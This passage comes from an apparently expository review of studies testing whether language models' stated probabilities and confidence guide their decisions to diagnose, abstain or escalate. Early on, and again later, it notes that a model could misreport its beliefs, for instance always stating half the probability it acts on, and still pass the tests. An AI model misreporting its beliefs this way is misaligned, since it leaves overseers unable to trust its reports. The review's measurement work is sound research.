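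Passing both tests doesn't prove that a model holds the belief it states. Yamin and colleagues prove that if both conditions hold, some near-rational agent with exactly the stated beliefs would produce the same data. They describe passing as closer to failing to refute the report than to confirming it, and note that a sophisticated agent could misreport its beliefs and still pass. The sufficiency condition is especially weak on its own, since an agent that states random numbers and acts at random also meets it.

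A model that always states half the probability it acts on would pass the tests, because halving keeps the cases in order and never gives two different beliefs the same number. The tests can show that a stated probability is a usable predictor of decisions, but they can't rule out that the model habitually states a different probability from the one it acts on.

### Results from four diagnosis tasks

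Yamin and colleagues applied the tests to structural heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and of crying in children. The first two tasks used real patient data, and an expert in paediatric medicine built the probability models for the other two. The language models tested were GPT-5 at two reasoning settings, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, all released in 2025. Each task had 200 cases, and every model answered each case five times. The models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

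The sufficiency condition failed in all 16 pairings of task and model. To measure the size of the failure, Yamin and colleagues trained one program to predict the disease from the stated probability alone and another from both the probability and the action. The table shows the percentage by which adding the action reduced the squared error on new cases.

| Task | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | GPT-5, high reasoning | DeepSeek R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
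|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 18.4 | 9.9 | 22.4 | 14.6 |
| Crying | 6.3 | 6.9 | −3.5 | 11.1 |
| Fever | −0.1 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Diabetes | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | about 30 |
| Average | 6.2 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 15.2 |

Yamin and colleagues call the discrepancies small for the strongest models, which is fair for fever and diabetes but not for heart disease. Even an average of 5% is a larger discrepancy than it seems, because most of the squared error comes from randomness that no predictor could remove. In the example of the 100 patients, the disease was twice as common among those the model diagnosed as among the rest, yet adding the action as a predictor would reduce the squared error by only 4.8% (from 0.21 to 0.20).

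The count of 16 failures out of 16 probably overstates how uniform the problem is. The reduction in error was clearly above zero in only eight pairings. The test behind the count compares each data point with its nearest neighbours. If the five repeats of a case were entered as separate data points, many of those neighbours would be the same patient, with the same outcome and usually the same action, which would make the action look informative.

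Rounding can also make an honest model fail. Suppose it believes one patient has a 27% chance of the disease and another has a 33% chance, states "30%" for both, and diagnoses only the second. Over many such pairs, the disease will be more common among the patients it diagnoses. Random variation in the stated probability has the same effect. Recalibrating the probabilities against actual outcomes did not remove the failures, but recalibration can't restore detail lost to rounding.

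Unlike a probability for a yes-or-no outcome, a danger rating can't fully describe the belief behind it, because the hidden severity in the triage task has several levels. A model may give the same rating to a patient who is certainly in moderate danger and to one who is probably fine but might be dying. It could sensibly treat the two patients differently, but it would then fail the sufficiency condition.

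The ordering results were better. The margin was clearly above zero in nine of the 16 pairings, and the data were compatible with a margin of zero in six. Only Llama 4 Scout on fever clearly violated the condition, by a small amount (−0.011). None of the models had a clearly positive margin on diabetes. The largest margin was Llama's on crying, at 0.27, but that pairing also had the worst failure of sufficiency on the nearest-neighbour test. A model's choices can therefore follow its stated probability closely and still depend on a lot of information that the probability leaves out.

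Yamin and colleagues also tested whether the stated probabilities were consistent with each other. The probability a model gives that a patient has a disease should equal the average of the probabilities it would give after learning the answer to a further question, weighted by the probability it gives each answer. The models' probabilities were usually far from this average. Models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this one, so a model's stated probabilities can guide its decisions even when they break the rules of probability.

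### Belief as a hidden quantity

Rounding and noise matter less if the researcher doesn't equate the belief with any single answer. Smolin and Wilder treat the belief as a hidden number between 0 and 1 that affects all of a model's answers about a case. They applied this approach to screening for chronic kidney disease, finding the werewolf in transcripts of the party game Werewolf, and predicting which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average outcome.

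The 16 answers per case consisted of a numerical probability, a choice among five probability ranges, a five-point rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and 13 yes-or-no decisions. One of the decisions was a plain question, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 came in three wordings with four versions each. In the kidney domain, the wordings were:

- screen if the probability of disease is at least t;
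- decide, given that missing a case is r times as bad as screening a healthy patient;
- accept or decline a bet that gains r points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.

For a risk-neutral agent, the last two wordings both imply a treatment threshold of 1/(1 + r), where r = B/H. When r is 2, 4, 9 or 19, the threshold is 33.3%, 20%, 10% or 5%, respectively. Smolin and Wilder used these thresholds as the values of t.

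In Smolin and Wilder's statistical model, the stated probability varies randomly around the hidden belief, and each yes-or-no decision follows a logistic regression on that belief, with its own intercept and a positive slope. They fitted the model on one set of cases. For new cases, they inferred the hidden belief from the three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred it from the decisions and predicted the probability answers. A single number per case can predict this many different answers only if the answers are consistent with each other.

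The concordance index measures how often the prediction correctly ranks two cases that received different answers, and guessing would score 0.5. For highly capable models, the index was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60% to 90% of the variance in the answers. Weaker models scored much lower. Across the nine models, which ranged from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, predictability largely increased with general capability. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions.

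For the most capable models, a curve fitted to two of the three wordings in two of the domains also predicted decisions in the remaining wording and domain with high accuracy. This suggests that a fitted curve may be useful outside the task that produced it, although the prompts for all of these decisions stated either the threshold for acting or the stakes.

Collecting 16 answers per case is expensive, so it is useful to know how well a single stated probability can replace them. Smolin and Wilder divided its concordance above chance by that of all the other answers together. For example, if the other answers together reach 0.90 and the single probability reaches 0.87, with chance at 0.50, the share recovered is 0.37/0.40, or 92.5%. The share was over 90% for the best models, so asking them once for a probability is probably good enough. For weak models, a single probability summarized the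 hidden belief much less well, and that belief was itself only loosely related to their actions.

The hidden belief also does better on the sufficiency condition. At a given hidden belief, the remaining association between decision and outcome was below 5% of the outcome's base rate for highly capable models. The example of the 100 patients would score 17% on the same measure. This suggests that some of the failures in the diagnosis tasks came from noisy or rounded probabilities, but the results aren't directly comparable. The tasks and most of the models were different, and Smolin and Wilder infer the hidden belief partly from the decision they are testing, which makes the test easier to pass.

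### The same choice in three wordings

Smolin and Wilder estimated each model's decision threshold separately for each wording. A model that followed every instruction exactly would have a threshold of 10% whether the prompt stated "at least 10%", a ninefold cost or a bet at nine to one.

Thresholds were plotted for Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5.6 Terra. GPT-5.6 Terra's thresholds came closest to the instructed values and differed little between wordings. In the weaker models, the threshold varied systematically with the wording and was often higher for bets.

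A weak model can thus have a coherent belief about a case but no single threshold for acting on it. Someone who tested it only with bets would judge it more reluctant to act than someone who stated the threshold outright, and neither result could be taken as the model's overall attitude to risk. If wording changes the threshold by more than two models differ, ranking them is not very informative.

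The statistical model assumes that the hidden belief equals the stated probability on average, so the stated probability sets the hidden belief's scale. If a language model always stated half the probability it acts on, the estimates of its hidden belief and threshold would be half their true values in every wording. Comparisons between wordings for the same language model would still be valid, but comparisons with the instructed threshold would not.

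The results for the strongest model also reveal little about how cautious it is by default. Twelve of the decisions specify a threshold or the stakes, so a model that applies them perfectly is following instructions. Only the plain question lets the model decide how much risk to accept.

### Confidence and the decision to abstain

Kumaran and colleagues tried to change a model's confidence directly. They measured confidence mainly as the probability a model assigned to its answer in the first round, before it could abstain. They rescaled these probabilities using a separate set of 1,000 questions so that, for example, answers with 70% confidence would be right about 70% of the time. This removes most of the differences that come from how models use the scale, which is not possible with a danger rating.

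The models are old by the standards of late 2026: GPT-4o (May 2024), a version of DeepSeek-V3 (first released in December 2024), Gemma 3 27B (March 2025) and Qwen3-Next 80B (September 2025). None of them is a reasoning model.

Higher confidence predicted less abstention in all four models. The fitted threshold was 74.2% for DeepSeek and 38.4% for Gemma. The fitted curves predict that DeepSeek would abstain about 74% of the time and Gemma about 28% at a confidence of 55% and average difficulty. That looks like a real difference in caution, at least under this prompt. GPT-4o's published threshold of 77% is less certain, because the coefficients that Kumaran and colleagues report for confidence alone (an intercept of 2.746 and a slope of −4.871) imply about 56%.

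For GPT-4o, confidence had roughly ten times the effect of the other factors tested, such as the question's difficulty and subject. But it left much of the behaviour unpredicted, with a pseudo-R² of only 0.11, where 1 is perfect prediction. Adding a second measure, verbal confidence, improved the prediction in all four models. The correlation between the two measures was only about 0.3 to 0.4, so neither fully accounts for what the decision depends on.

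In another round, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. All four abstained more as the threshold rose, though Gemma did so reliably only after the prompt was reworded. The models did not apply the thresholds exactly. At a confidence of 80%, a model should ideally be equally likely to answer or abstain when the threshold is also 80%, but GPT-4o reached that point at a threshold of about 46%, Gemma at 54% and DeepSeek at 76%.

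This round also shows why the belief should be measured before the decision. When the researchers measured GPT-4o's confidence in the same round as the threshold instruction, it had a correlation of −0.91 with abstention, and the threshold appeared to have little effect (0.11). With confidence from the first round, the correlations were −0.69 for confidence and 0.63 for the threshold. The later confidence measure already reflected the instruction, so an analyst who used it would have concluded that the model hardly responded to the threshold.

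The causal evidence comes from activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity while it processes a prompt. Kumaran and colleagues averaged Gemma's activity separately over 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted the difference between the two averages on 500 new questions. Gemma abstained about 28% of the time without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence.

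This shows that something in that pattern controls abstention, but it is less clear that it is confidence in the answer. The researchers selected the 50 questions by how far the probability of the best answer exceeded the probability of *abstaining*, in prompts that already offered abstention. The pattern may therefore contain a plain tendency to abstain. Their analysis attributes 67% of the effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining to the real answers. But this shift in probabilities is nearly the same thing as the decision, because Gemma always gave the most probable response and so abstained exactly when abstaining was more probable than every real answer.

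### Confidence that reflects readiness to act

In a later experiment, Kumaran avoided much of this problem by taking the pattern from Gemma 4 31B's activity just after it had answered, before any mention of abstention. The pattern was the difference in activity between answers with high and low verbal confidence, minus the part shared with confidence based on answer probabilities. Shifting the model's activity towards low verbal confidence raised abstention. Shifting it towards high verbal confidence lowered abstention slightly, perhaps because abstention was already low. This is better evidence that whatever underlies stated confidence also affects the decision.

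Kumaran also compared how well stated confidence predicts whether a model withholds an answer with how well it predicts whether the answer is right. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, stated confidence scored an average of 0.16 higher for withholding than for correctness, across 46 combinations of eight models, four question sets and different prompts and rating formats. For confidence based on answer probabilities, the average difference was indistinguishable from zero.

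A confidence threshold alone can produce this kind of gap. If a model withholds every answer below a confidence of 60, its confidence will perfectly separate kept from withheld answers, however poorly it predicts correctness. To rule out this explanation, Kumaran removed the part of verbal confidence that it shared with the answer probabilities. In the models that don't reason before answering, the remainder still predicted abstention (a median of 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). In Gemma 4, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity just after the answer predicted the later decision (0.94) much better than it predicted correctness (about 0.66).

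If a model's caution already lowers its stated confidence, the regression may not detect that caution. Suppose two models have the same chance of being right on every question. On the harder questions, the cautious model states a confidence of 50 and abstains, while the bold one states 80 and answers. If both abstain whenever their stated confidence is below 65, the regression estimates the same threshold for both and shows no difference in risk attitude. Comparing confidence with accuracy would show that the models rate the same chance differently, but not why.

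### When irrelevant images change the choice

A model's decision can also change while its stated belief stays the same. Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, had eight GPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, choose repeatedly between a bond and a stock. The bond always paid $3. The stock paid either $10 or −$10, with a 75% chance of the gain if it was a "good" stock and 25% if it was a "bad" one. Each stock lasted for six rounds, and the models saw its payoff after every round, whichever asset they had chosen.

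The correct probability that the stock is good is easy to calculate. After k gains in n rounds it is

1 / (1 + 3^(n − 2k))

so two gains in three rounds make it 75%. If p is that probability, the stock's expected payoff is 10p − 5 dollars, which is more than the bond's $3 only if p is above 0.8.

Before each choice, Zheng showed the model an image, and the model described what past events the image brought to mind. The images ranged from a successful marriage proposal to a losing sports team. Zheng chose them at random and told the models that the images had nothing to do with the investment. Ten volunteers had rated how positive or negative each image was, and Zheng sorted the images into ten groups by their average rating.

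Each step up in the rating raised the chance of choosing the stock by 1.68 percentage points, after controlling for the model's last stated probability. Zheng multiplies this by ten to get the headline figure of 16.8 points, but there are only nine steps from the lowest group to the highest, which gives about 15. Stated probabilities stayed close to the correct values and rose by about 0.03 points per step, which was indistinguishable from zero. At the same stated probability, a model was more likely to buy the stock after a cheerful image than after a sad one, especially at middling probabilities.

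Part of the contrast may come from timing. The models chose soon after seeing the image, but stated a probability only later, after seeing the stock's payoff. When Zheng asked for the probability straight after the image, the image had a small but statistically significant effect on the stated belief too. The models also had to reply with the single word "stock" or "bond", which gave them little chance to deliberate, and the effect was weaker in the GPT-5 series. But a gap between belief and choice remained when Zheng told the models to use only their stated probability, and when there were no images. The models often bought the stock at probabilities well below 0.8.

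Neither of Yamin and colleagues' conditions would detect the effect of the images. Zheng assigned the images at random, so they carry no information about whether the stock is good, and a choice that depends on them doesn't violate the sufficiency condition. The ordering condition can hold too, since the models still bought the stock more often when they considered it more likely to be good. In both tests, the influence of the images would be indistinguishable from random noise. In the regression, the same model would appear more willing to take risks after seeing mostly cheerful images than after seeing mostly sad ones.

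A small amount of training can have a similar effect. Zheng trained copies of GPT-4o mini on invented restaurant reviews. The copy trained on positive reviews chose the stock 51% of the time, compared with 42% for the copy trained on negative reviews. For copies trained on positive and negative financial news, the figures were 59% and 34%. A risk attitude measured before such training may not apply afterwards, even if the training has nothing to do with risk.

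### Checking a belief measure before fitting a curve

Nearly all of these tests need only a model's answers, so a researcher can run them on any task with known outcomes. In a simulation such as the triage task, the patient's hidden severity can serve as the outcome.

1. Take a few hundred cases and collect several ratings and several decisions for each, all in separate conversations.

2. Sort the cases into five bands by rating and plot how often the model takes the cautious action in each. Small dips between neighbouring bands may be chance. If there is no overall rise, the rating doesn't predict the decision and there is no point in fitting an attitude to it.

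3. Predict the outcome from the rating alone, then from the rating and the decision together, and compare the errors on new cases. All the repeats of a case should go into the same part of the data, so that the test cases are really new. To see what chance alone would produce, shuffle the decisions among cases with nearly equal ratings and repeat the comparison.

4. If the decision adds information, repeat the comparison with the average of several ratings. If the extra information mostly disappears, noise or rounding was the likely cause, and the averages are the better input for the curve. If it remains, ask for the belief in a second form, such as the probability of a defined event, and check whether the two answers together do better.

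5. Compare how well the rating predicts the decision with how well it predicts the outcome. A large gap is only a warning, since a sharp threshold can produce one. It becomes more worrying if the rating still predicts the decision, but not the outcome, after the researcher has removed what it shares with an independent measure of severity.

6. Add something irrelevant to half of the prompts, such as a cheerful or gloomy remark about the weather, and fit the curve to each half. If the curve moves by as much as the models differ from one another, the ranking of the models depends on incidental context.

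7. Change something relevant, and change it in more than one way. Suppose that lowering a patient's oxygen saturation raises the rating from 40 to 60, and that adding chest pain to the notes does the same. If the rating captures what the decision depends on, the model should act in both cases as it usually does at 60. If it sends the patient with chest pain to emergency care and keeps watching the other, the decision depends on something that the rating doesn't record.

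These checks have no agreed pass marks, and a perfect result is unlikely. If a model fails step 2, its belief-to-decision curve isn't worth reporting. If it fails only step 6 or 7, researchers can still report the curve if they describe the prompts and cases it came from and don't present it as a general attitude to risk.

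## Testing whether decisions respond to stated costs

A belief-to-decision curve shows where a model switches from one action to another, but not where it should switch. If a model hands a task to a person whenever its chance of being right is below 60%, that threshold could be too risky or too cautious, depending on the cost of a mistake. Once the prompt states the costs, a researcher can calculate the right threshold and measure how far the model's threshold is from it. The researcher can also change the costs while keeping the cases the same, and see whether the model's threshold moves.

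### Acting or asking a person

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju asked eight models to predict whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user would prefer. The prompt included a probability, which was the accuracy of a simple statistical rule in similar cases. After each prediction, the model chose either to act on it or to escalate, which means handing the decision to a person.

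For each model, they fitted a straight line to the escalation rates at different accuracies and found where the line crosses 50%.

| Model | Fitted threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% |

The higher a model's threshold, the more readily it escalates instead of acting. The paper's introduction reverses this relationship. All eight models escalated less as the accuracy rose, but their overall escalation rates differed widely. Neither size nor family predicted the threshold, and the two GPT-5 models' thresholds are 38 points apart.

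A straight line can easily give a threshold above 100%, even though no probability can be that high. Suppose a model escalates 90% of cases at an accuracy of 60% and 70% of cases at an accuracy of 95%. The line falls 20 points over 35 points of accuracy, so it would need another 35 points to fall to 50%, which puts the threshold at an accuracy of 130%. If the line stayed straight, the model would still escalate about two thirds of cases when it was certain to be right. The distance above 100% means little, so these figures can't show whether Llama 3.3 or Mixtral is more cautious.

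None of these thresholds is right or wrong, because the prompts that produced them stated no costs. If an error costs R times as much as escalating, then, as with the icy road, a model should escalate when its chance of being wrong is above 1/R. The threshold for acting is therefore a 1 − 1/R chance of being right, which is 75% for R = 4. By this formula, GPT-5-mini acted as if an error cost about twice as much as escalating, and Llama 4 Maverick as if it cost 12 or 13 times as much.

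The formula assumes that the person always gets the answer right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives a version for a small model that hands over to a larger, fallible one. If the helper is right with probability q, the threshold falls to q − 1/R (ignoring the cost of finishing the task). With R = 4 and a helper who is right 90% of the time, the threshold is 65%. This matters for the hotel task because staff can't know for certain whether a guest will cancel. A model that took this into account would act at some accuracies below the simpler formula's threshold.

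### What changed when the prompt stated a cost

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two of the models that acting on a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating. They also varied how much the models reasoned before replying. The table shows the percentage of decisions that matched the 75% rule.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No cost, little or no reasoning | 62.0 | 64.7 |
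| Cost stated | 63.9 | 75.8 |
| More reasoning | 61.9 | 73.2 |
| Cost stated and more reasoning | 78.8 | 87.1 |

For Qwen3.5-9B, neither reasoning nor the cost statement did much alone, but together they added almost 17 points. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju argue that reasoning lets the model use the cost information, and the cost statement gives it a reason to escalate. GPT-5-mini gained 11 points from the cost statement alone, even at its lowest reasoning setting.

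It is less clear that either model used the stated cost ratio of four. Both started with thresholds well below 75%, so anything that made them more cautious, even just the mention of a costly mistake, would have improved their scores. The prompting experiment used only one cost ratio, so it can't distinguish use of the ratio from general caution. A stronger test would add a ratio of 1.5, for which the right threshold is 33% and both models should escalate less. Testing Llama 4 Maverick at a ratio of four would also be informative, because it would have to escalate less than it does by default.

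The scores in the rows without a stated cost also need careful reading, because a model that escalates at 60% but not at 70% scores lower for breaking a rule it was not given.

Fine-tuning (further training on examples) had a much larger effect. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B to write out the calculation before deciding. The model subtracts the accuracy given in the prompt from 100% to get the error rate, multiplies that by the cost ratio, and escalates if the result is above 1. At an accuracy of 80%, for example, a ratio of 4 gives 0.8, so the model should act, while a ratio of 10 gives 2, so it should escalate. The trained model made the right choice at least 98% of the time in every combination of task and wording, including those with the film task, which it had not been trained on. However, the test used the same six cost ratios as the training.

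Without the accuracy figure in the prompt, the share of correct decisions fell to about 84%, and to between 48% and 68% at a ratio of four. The model made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and did the arithmetic correctly. It had learned to apply costs to a probability but not to estimate how likely its answers were to be correct.

Training only the final choice seems to work less well than training the calculation. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, trained the small open model OLMo 3 7B to answer or abstain at stated thresholds of 50% and 90%, without any written reasoning. At a threshold of 30%, which was not in the training data, the model answered 17% of questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at the stricter threshold of 50%. At a threshold of 75% it answered 1%, but a request to keep the reply to a few words raised this to more than 93%. A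 version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but the same request also removed its caution.

### Inferring what a model thinks of its accuracy

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also inferred each model's self-estimated accuracy from its decisions, without asking for it. They measured how often the model escalates when the prompt gives no accuracy figure, then found the stated accuracy at which it escalates equally often. For example, if a model escalates 30% of loan cases without a figure and also 30% when the prompt gives an accuracy of 85%, its self-estimated accuracy is 85%.

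By this method, the models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. Their average self-estimates ranged from 76% for Llama 3.3 70B to 97% for Mixtral 8x7B, while their actual accuracy averaged 75% to 80%.

The inference is valid only if removing the figure changes the model's belief but not its threshold, and that may not be the case. A statistic in the prompt might make the task look like one meant for a machine, or make the possibility of error more prominent. Either effect would change how readily the model escalates at a given belief, and the method would misclassify that change as over- or underconfidence.

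The threshold may also depend on the subject. GPT-5-mini's self-estimate was 38 points too low in one loan condition and 27 points too high in one toxicity condition. It may have misjudged its accuracy by that much, or it may treat a wrong loan decision as worse than a wrongly labelled comment. A fifth task offers some evidence for the second explanation. Six of the models predicted whom people would want a self-driving car to save in an accident. They escalated 68% to 98% of these cases with the accuracy figure and 71% to 100% without it, so the subject seems to have mattered far more than the probability.

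A shallow curve also makes the self-estimate sensitive to small changes in the escalation rate. In the example of the 130% threshold, a 5-point change in the escalation rate corresponds to a change of almost 9 points in accuracy. Several of the curves both rise and fall, so the same escalation rate can match more than one accuracy. A simple check would be to ask the model, in a separate conversation, how likely its prediction is to be right, and compare its answer with the inferred value.

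### Raising the penalty for a wrong answer

To find out whether decisions follow the *size* of a cost, a researcher has to vary it. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, did this with a test called RiskEval. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points, and abstaining earns nothing. If c is the model's confidence, the expected score for answering is

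c − λ(1 − c)

which is positive when c is above λ/(1 + λ). With a penalty of 1, the threshold is 1/2, or 50%. With a penalty of 10 it is 10/11, or about 91%, and with a penalty of 100 it is 99%. A model that is 80% confident can expect 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points from answering under a penalty of 1, but 0.8 − 2 = −1.2 points under a penalty of 10. It should answer in the first case and abstain in the second.

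Wang and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, with penalties of up to 100. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The researchers gave the models the scoring rule but not the threshold, and asked for an answer and a confidence. As the penalty rose, the models' abstention rates and stated confidence hardly changed, and they still answered almost every question.

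Two measures compare each decision with the model's own stated confidence. *Policy consistency* is the share of decisions that match the rule "answer if confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ)". *Regret* is the expected score that a model gives up by breaking the rule:

regret = (1 + λ) · |c − λ/(1 + λ)|

Regret is zero when the decision follows the rule. If a model with a confidence of 70% answers under a penalty of λ = 10, its regret is 11 × 0.209 = 2.3 points. Wang and colleagues also divide regret by 1 + λ, so that large penalties don't dominate the average. In the example this gives 0.209, the distance between the model's confidence and the threshold.

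GPQA Diamond gives the clearest evidence, because several models' confidence was fairly accurate there. GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 86%, and its calibration error (the typical gap between confidence and accuracy) was about 9 points. But for penalties of 10 or more, only 16% of its decisions followed the rule. Its average score, divided by 1 + λ, was −0.18, compared with the 0.01 it would have scored if a program had applied the threshold to its stated confidence. Risk aversion can't explain why GPT-5-mini abstained less often than the rule requires, because a risk-averse agent would abstain more often.

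Both measures can make an overconfident model look good. A model that always states 100% and always answers has perfect consistency and no regret, however often it is wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, for example, for penalties of 10 or more, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest consistency, at 62%, but a calibration error of 73 points. The reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 had a smaller calibration error, 47 points, but the lowest consistency, at 12%. Researchers should therefore report these measures alongside accuracy. The ten models' decisions did not respond to the penalty, but the models were also so overconfident that, even with the threshold applied for them, they would all have scored below zero on these questions and done better to abstain every time.

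The prompt's wording may partly explain this result, since "provide your best answer" sounds like a request to answer. Wang and colleagues tried a second prompt with instructions to use confidence to decide and to abstain if it was too low. This made almost no difference, but the second prompt still included a request for the best answer.

### Stated thresholds and stated penalties

These results seem to conflict with those of Kumaran and colleagues, whose four models abstained more as an instructed confidence threshold rose. The difference may be partly because Wang and colleagues gave the model only a penalty, so it had to work out the threshold.

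The arithmetic probably isn't the obstacle, because turning a penalty of 10 into a confidence threshold of 10/11 is easier than most of the school mathematics that the same models solved. More likely, they don't attempt the conversion unless the prompt directs them to. One could test this by adding guidance like that in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, by Yamin and colleagues, which explains how to weight each outcome by its probability and add up the results. In one of its examples, the choice is between a certain cost of 50 and a loss of 300 if an event with probability 0.20 occurs. The expected loss is 60, so the certain cost is better. If such guidance made the models' abstention follow the penalty, that would show they had been skipping the conversion.

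Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, stated both the threshold and the scoring rule. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 factual questions. All four abstained more as the threshold rose from 0 to 90%. Under a penalty of 1, all four also scored higher when the prompt stated the rule than when it didn't, with Grok 4 improving from 0.02 to 0.22. But at penalties of 3 and 9, every model scored below zero, which is worse than abstaining on every question. Based on the scores alone, the models could have misapplied the threshold or applied it correctly to inflated confidence. Inflated confidence probably contributed, because scores improved in every case when each model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed.

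An increase in abstention doesn't prove that a model is following the threshold. Moon used the same rule with 12 versions of four small open models. At a threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding one line telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Moon acknowledges that abstention had little room to rise, but without the line, it fell by 5.5 points for the same increase in the threshold.

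Moon also compared decisions about the same question at different thresholds. An agent with a fixed belief may answer at a 50% threshold and abstain at 75%, but never the reverse. Decisions broke this pattern on 13.5% of questions on average and 40% in the worst case.

In a further test, Moon showed the model its own earlier answer, stated the chance that it was correct, and asked whether to give that answer or abstain, so the model only had to compare two numbers. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changes the right decision for stated chances between 60% and 85%, but not for 20%, 40% or 95%. Moon measured how much more the threshold changed decisions in the first group than in the second. A model that followed the rule exactly would score 1, and the average was 0.04. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.46, but its abstention on real questions rose by only about 3 points as the threshold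 went from 50% to 90%. Evidently, a model that can apply a threshold to a supplied number won't necessarily apply it to its own confidence.

Moon's models had at most 32 billion parameters, and most of those that Wang and colleagues tested date from 2025. The most recent strong model in any of these studies, GPT-5.6 Terra, came close to the instructed thresholds in Smolin and Wilder's comparison of wordings, which suggests that stronger models are getting better at following them. However, its decisions concerned outside events, and the results for older models can't establish whether the strongest models of late 2026 also withhold their own answers when the stakes are high.

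### Sensitivity to belief and sensitivity to stakes

The slope of a belief-to-decision curve measures sensitivity to belief at fixed costs. Sensitivity to stakes is how strongly decisions change with the costs when belief stays the same. The table gives invented abstention rates for four models at penalties of 1 and 9, for which the right thresholds are 50% and 90%.

| Model | 40% sure, penalty 1 | 80% sure, penalty 1 | 40% sure, penalty 9 | 80% sure, penalty 9 |
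|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the rule | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Sensitive to belief only | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Sensitive to stakes only | 20% | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Sensitive to neither | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

A test needs several penalties, and confidence levels on both sides of each threshold. If the only penalty is 1, the model that responds only to belief looks almost perfect. The decisions of the model that follows the rule appear unrelated to its belief when the only penalty is 9, because 40% and 80% are both below the threshold.

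Real models come close to the two mixed cases. In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's study, Qwen3.5-9B without extended reasoning escalated less as the supplied accuracy rose, but its decisions barely improved when the prompt stated a cost. When given no accuracy figure, their fine-tuned version adjusted its decisions to the cost ratio but used much the same made-up accuracy each time.

A researcher can estimate both sensitivities with one regression:

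logit P(abstain) = β₀ + β_S · (right threshold) − β_B · (belief)

If a model follows the rule apart from random noise, β₀ is zero and the two slopes are equal. In Kumaran and colleagues' threshold experiment, the ratio β_B/β_S ranged from 0.66 for Gemma 3 27B to 1.80 for GPT-4o. A one-point rise in GPT-4o's confidence therefore offset a 1.8-point rise in the threshold, so GPT-4o gave its confidence too much weight relative to the instructed threshold.

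A single threshold may hide differences in how a model responds to rewards for abstaining and penalties for errors. If abstaining earns r points and an error loses λ, the right threshold for answering is (r + λ)/(1 + λ), so a reward of 0.5 with no penalty and a penalty of 1 with no reward both give 50%. *I-CALM* (Moon, 2026) found that models responded far more to the reward than to the penalty.

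Sun and colleagues' three tasks don't vary the stakes, so they measure only how a model's decisions change with its beliefs. A triage model whose decisions change sharply with its stated probability of an emergency might respond to that probability in the same way even if the prompt said that missing an emergency was ten times worse than before. An operator who expects the stakes to change would need to test separately whether the model's decisions respond to them.

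If a model's decisions respond to its beliefs but not to the stakes, the operator can have the model state a probability and let a program apply the threshold. The program's decisions are only as good as that probability. Moon tried this with the small models, using their own assessments of whether their answers were correct, rescaled to match their accuracy on a set of quiz questions. On questions from the same source, with a threshold of 50%, the program clearly did better than the line about replying "I abstain". When Moon fitted the rescaling on one set of questions and applied it to a different set, with a threshold of 75%, the program did worse than always abstaining.

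## Comparing models, domains and people

Sun and colleagues ran their three tasks on six models and 100 people. They conclude that most of the models behave consistently when the same situation recurs, that most keep the same rank in caution across tasks, and that the six together cover a narrower range of risk attitudes than people do. The results support the first two conclusions fairly well, although a rating habit or a fixed decision rule could produce the same pattern as a risk attitude. The third rests on a comparison that would make people look more varied than the models even if they were not.

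### Repeated runs

In every task, each model faced the low-risk, moderate-risk and high-risk conditions 30 times each. In the table, rating variation is the standard deviation of the danger ratings within a condition, as a percentage of their mean. Modal share is the percentage of decisions that fell in the model's most common category.

| Model | Rating variation: drone | Triage | Investment | Modal share: drone | Triage | Investment |
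|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 8.0 | 100 | 100 | 86 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 6.3 | 89 | 91 | 83 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8.7 | 3.5 | 8.9 | 94 | 100 | 70 |
| Grok 4 | 24.3 | 12.1 | 12.0 | 78 | 66 | 97 |
| Qwen3-Max | 51.6 | 7.6 | 1.5 | 100 | 93 | 96 |

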